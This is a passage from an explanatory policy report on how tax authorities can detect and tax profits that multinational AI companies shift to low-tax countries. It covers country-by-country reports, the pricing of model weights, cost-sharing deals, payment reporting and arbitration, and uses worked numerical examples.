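A multinational group with revenue of at least €750 million must file a country-by-country report, which lists its revenue, profit, tax, employees and physical assets in each country where it operates. The example company's report would show $20 billion of profit and very few employees in Z, which would give H an obvious reason to start an audit.

L would not see the report, because the parent company files it with H's tax authority, which shares it only with countries where the group has a subsidiary or a permanent establishment. By June 2019, 79 countries had signed the agreement for exchanging these reports, according to the Tax Foundation, but signing would not get L the report. Even if L received it, the report would not show the group's $10 billion of sales to customers in L, because companies list revenue by the location of the seller, not the customer.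 Governments may use the reports to choose which companies to audit, but they may not use them to calculate a company's tax with a formula.

The European Union now requires large groups to publish similar reports. But companies must give separate figures only for EU members and countries on the EU's tax blacklists, and may combine the rest of the world into one total. Publication seems to affect behaviour. The Tax Foundation, which is wary of such rules, cites research by Overesch and Wolff indicating that European banks paid more tax after an earlier law made them publish figures by country.

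Latif (2024), in *Why the U.N. Must Put AI and Data on the Tax Agenda*, proposes adding each group's data collection, data processing and AI development to the reports. This would help an auditor see how the company had divided the work. But L would gain more if the reports included a line for sales by customer location, which is a simpler addition, and if each country where those sales were large had a right to receive the report.

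### Estimates of the profit in havens

Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman measured profit shifting by comparing foreign-owned companies with local ones. In most countries, foreign-owned companies earn slightly less profit per dollar of wages than local companies, but in tax havens they earn many times more. The method treats this excess as shifted profit. For example, if foreign-owned companies in a haven paid $1 billion in wages and reported $8 billion of profit, while local companies earned 40 cents of profit per dollar of wages, $7.6 billion would count as shifted.

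On this basis, they estimated that multinationals moved 36% of the profit they earned outside their home countries to tax havens in 2015, or more than $600 billion. The *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* estimated that the share had hardly changed by 2022, after years of reform, at 35%, or about $1 trillion.

Some economists think these figures are too high. A company can be unusually profitable in Ireland because it has an excellent factory there, and the method would still count the excess profit as shifted. Blouin and Robinson showed that American statistics can also count the same profit twice when one foreign subsidiary owns another. Their correction reduced one estimate of the US revenue loss in 2012 from 30–45% of corporate tax revenue to 4–8%. The double-counting criticism applies less to estimates that leave out income from other subsidiaries.

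A German study that used confidential country-by-country reports also found much less profit shifting. German multinationals moved about $5.8 billion a year to tax havens, equal to 4.3% of the profit reported in Germany, according to Miller's *Artificial Intelligence and the Global Minimum Tax*. This does not directly contradict the 36% figure, which is a share of foreign profit and covers companies from every country, including American ones with valuable software and patents.

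AI companies resemble those American companies more than German manufacturers. If the example company paid $100 million in wages in Z, and local firms earned 40 cents of profit per dollar of wages, the method would count $19.96 billion of the company's $20 billion profit in Z as shifted. But an auditor in H could not bill the company based on this calculation, because the arm's-length principle would require the auditor to show which price inside the group was wrong.

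### Pricing a model that nobody sells

The example company's most valuable asset is probably its model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Customers pay for the model's answers, and those payments are weak evidence of what the weights would sell for. The company has no reason to sell the weights to outsiders, so the closest comparison may be an open-weight model a few months behind, whose weights are free. Training cost is no better a guide, because a $1 billion training run can produce either the leading model or one that nobody uses.

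A model also loses value quickly when a better one appears, so much of the lasting value may be in the company's ability to train the next one, which depends on its researchers, methods and data. If a group sells Z the weights of one model at a price that is fair for that model alone, but also lets Z have every later version, the price is far too low.

Data are just as hard to price. Equitable Growth's *Tackling AI, taxation, and the fair distribution of AI's benefits* notes that some training data are worth much more than other data, and that companies do not have to disclose how they value them. It suggests learning from court cases that put a monetary value on AI systems. Such values need careful interpretation. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors about $3,000 a book to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies, but that sum reflected the damages it might have owed, not only what the text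 was worth for training.

It is also hard to say where a company produced its model. Latif describes a group that collects data in one country, processes it in a second and develops algorithms in a third. If a contractor in L labelled the data, L could tax only a small markup, as with the support office described earlier, however profitable the model became.

Latif would let countries tax AI profit according to where the data came from. That would help countries that supply a lot of data, but its source is often unclear. Faivre and Cen note that Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens. If 1% of those tokens were in L's main language, they might have come from L, from emigrants or from another country with the same language. They might also have contributed much more or much less than 1% of the model's value.

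### Cost-sharing deals

A group can avoid setting a yearly price for its technology by having its companies share the development costs. Each company pays in proportion to the benefits it expects and owns the rights for its part of the world. A company that joins later must also pay for the existing technology.

Apple had a cost-sharing agreement with its Irish subsidiaries, which gave them a claim on profits in return for paying part of the cost of research. US Senate investigators found that between 2009 and 2012 one subsidiary paid about $5 billion towards research and earned $74 billion in profit. Most of the research took place in the United States.

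Tax authorities have trouble challenging these deals afterwards. In 2005 a Luxembourg subsidiary of Amazon paid $254.5 million to join a cost-sharing agreement. The IRS argued that the existing technology was worth about $3.5 billion, but the US Tax Court largely sided with Amazon in 2017, and an appeals court agreed in 2019. In a similar case over a 2010 deal, Facebook valued its technology at $6.3 billion and the IRS at $19.9 billion. In 2025 the Tax Court reached a result much closer to Facebook's figure.

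Early agreements are particularly attractive for AI because a developer can sign one before a training run, when nobody can prove that the model will succeed. If Z pays $1 billion of a $3 billion development cost, it gets the foreign rights. If the model fails, the group has lost little by choosing Z, apart from the deductions it could have claimed at H's higher tax rate.

### An early sale to Z

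Suppose the example company sells the foreign rights to a new model to its subsidiary in Z before the model has any customers. The rights will earn $20 billion a year for five years, or $100 billion in total, if the model succeeds, and nothing if it fails. The company tells H that the chance of success is 2%, so it sets a price of $2 billion. Independent experts would have put the chance at 10% and the price at $10 billion. The example ignores interest for simplicity.

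The model succeeds. The table shows the tax over the five years, assuming Z lets its subsidiary deduct what it paid for the rights.

| Arrangement | Tax in H | Tax in Z | Total tax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H keeps the rights | $21.0 billion | none | $21.0 billion |
| Sale for $2 billion | $0.42 billion | $4.9 billion | $5.32 billion |
| Sale for $10 billion | $2.1 billion | $4.5 billion | $6.6 billion |
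| Z pays H 80% of the profit each year | $16.8 billion | $1.0 billion | $17.8 billion |

The low price saves the company $15.7 billion compared with leaving the rights in H. Most of that saving would remain at the fair price of $10 billion, because the model turned out to be worth ten times its expected value. A fair price protects H only on average over many such sales, since H would collect $2.1 billion each time instead of having a 10% chance of $21 billion. But the company knows more about its models than H does, and it can choose to sell the promising ones. If its engineers privately think the chance of success is 50%, the fair price is $50 billion.

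Under a 15% minimum tax, the saving from the $2 billion sale would fall to $5.9 billion, ignoring the exclusion for payroll and assets. L collects nothing in any of these cases.

### Gains without profit or sales

A company's share price can help an auditor. If outside investors value the whole example company at $500 billion three months after it sold its foreign rights for $2 billion, the sale price looks absurdly low. Investors' expectations may have changed since the sale, but the company would have to explain why. If there is no such sale inside the group, H has no profit to tax until the company earns some, however high the share price, and the owners may have moved abroad by then.

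AI that a company uses only internally is harder to trace because no customer pays for it. Suppose a foreign bank has a subsidiary in country L with 1,000 call-center workers who cost $20 million a year. The bank replaces them with an AI system that costs $2 million a year to run, and its head office in country H charges the subsidiary $20 million a year for the service. The subsidiary's profit stays the same, the $18 million saving appears as profit in H, and L loses the taxes on the wages.

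L could argue that the fee should be cost plus 10%, or $2.2 million. The subsidiary's profit would then rise by $17.8 million, and L would collect $4.45 million more in tax. The bank would answer that an outside call center would have charged $20 million. Both arguments are reasonable, and the bank's private system has no market price that could settle the dispute.

### Formulas and later adjustments

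A formula based on the whole group's profit, like the one in Amount A, avoids most of these valuations. L would still need to know where the customers were, but countries can check sales much more easily than the value of a model.

As long as the arm's-length principle remains, H can correct a low price later. If the asset was hard to value when the group transferred it, OECD guidance lets a tax authority use the actual result as evidence that the original forecast was too low. The company can rebut this by showing that its forecast was sound and that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the result. The guidance does not apply if the difference between forecast and result would have changed the price by 20% or less.

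H should be careful with this power. If it used hindsight to set the price at $100 billion, it would tax the successful model as if success had been certain, without refunding tax on the nine similar models that failed. That would discourage risky development. A yearly payment that depends on Z's profit, as in the last row of the table, is a better remedy because it requires no forecast. The two sides must still agree on the percentage, and a company that wants to move profit to Z has little reason to offer 80%.

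### Reports from cloud providers and banks

Cloud providers already keep usage records that could help check a token tax, so they could report to tax authorities much as banks do under the Common Reporting Standard. If the example company reserved $10 billion of computing to serve foreign customers a month before it told H that the model had a 2% chance of success, the auditor would have strong evidence against the forecast.

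The records would not directly show the value of the model, and some providers are not independent of the developers. Officials would also have to separate AI from other computing. Faivre and Cen raise a similar problem with electricity. They ask whether power that runs a search engine counts as AI use if the search results later help train a model.

Payment records would be more useful to L. Since 2024, EU rules have required banks and card companies to report businesses that receive more than 25 cross-border payments in a quarter. L could require the same of its own banks, which it can audit and fine, without H's help. The reports would show how much people in L pay the example company, but not what they pay through a foreign reseller.

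L could also copy the threat in FATCA, the American law, and withhold 30% of payments to any large AI seller that refused to report its sales. If those payments were $10 billion a year, L would withhold $3 billion, as much as the company's profit there. The company would probably file the report, but it might instead raise its prices or ask H to retaliate. FATCA worked partly because the banks had no government powerful enough to protect them.

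Miller proposes an international AI system that would combine data from FATCA and the Common Reporting Standard. Better software could match more of the messy account records to the right people, but it could not determine the fair price of a model that no outsider had ever bought.

### When tax authorities disagree

If H raises the price of the rights from $2 billion to $10 billion, it adds $8 billion to the parent company's taxable profit. Z should then let the subsidiary deduct another $8 billion. If Z refuses, both countries tax the same $8 billion. Most treaties only require the two tax authorities to try to agree, and disputes over prices within a group often take more than two years to resolve.

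Under the OECD model, the company can demand arbitration, which forces a result, if the authorities have not agreed within two years. In the Multilateral Instrument's standard version, each authority submits a figure and a panel of three must choose one of them. If H submits $10 billion, Z submits $2 billion, and the panel thinks the right answer is $7 billion, the panel will choose H's figure because it is closer. Z would have won with $5 billion, so each side has a reason to submit a moderate figure.

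Many poorer countries distrust arbitration because they fear large legal bills and panels of experts from rich countries, and because the proceedings are usually secret. An AI treaty could limit arbitration to narrow factual questions, such as whether a cloud reseller's customers were in L or R. A small country could argue such a case with payment records, without hiring experts to value a model.

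### What a small tax office can use

Poorer countries have had trouble even joining the exchange of bank information. To receive reports, a country must usually also be able to collect and send them, which requires secure computer systems and trained staff. The OECD's December 2025 list names 42 developing countries that had not set a date to start exchanging. Parrinello recommends relaxing the requirement for tax authorities with little capacity.

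Johannesen, Riedel and Larsen (2026), in *Does automatic information exchange work in developing countries?*, studied South Africa using more than a million account reports. South African taxpayers had declared about $200 million of foreign financial income a year. This doubled to $400 million around 2016 and 2017, when the exchange began, but foreign banks were reporting about $800 million. Failing to declare foreign income raised a person's risk of being corrected by an auditor by only about one percentage point, from roughly 10%. The risk was much higher for people with large accounts, who were responsible for most of the improvement.

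Johannesen and colleagues conclude that a poorer country can benefit even if it checks only the largest accounts. Their statement that no low-income country had chosen to take part is out of date, since Rwanda and Uganda were due to start in 2025 and the OECD does not list either as late.

The same approach works better for AI than for bank accounts because a few companies make most AI sales. L could assign a small team to the ten largest AI sellers and ignore the rest. The team could compare each company's reported sales with payments through L's banks, which requires far less expertise than disputing the price of a model. For harder cases, L could join an audit with R or borrow specialists through Tax Inspectors Without Borders, an OECD and UN programme that sends experienced auditors to work alongside local officials.
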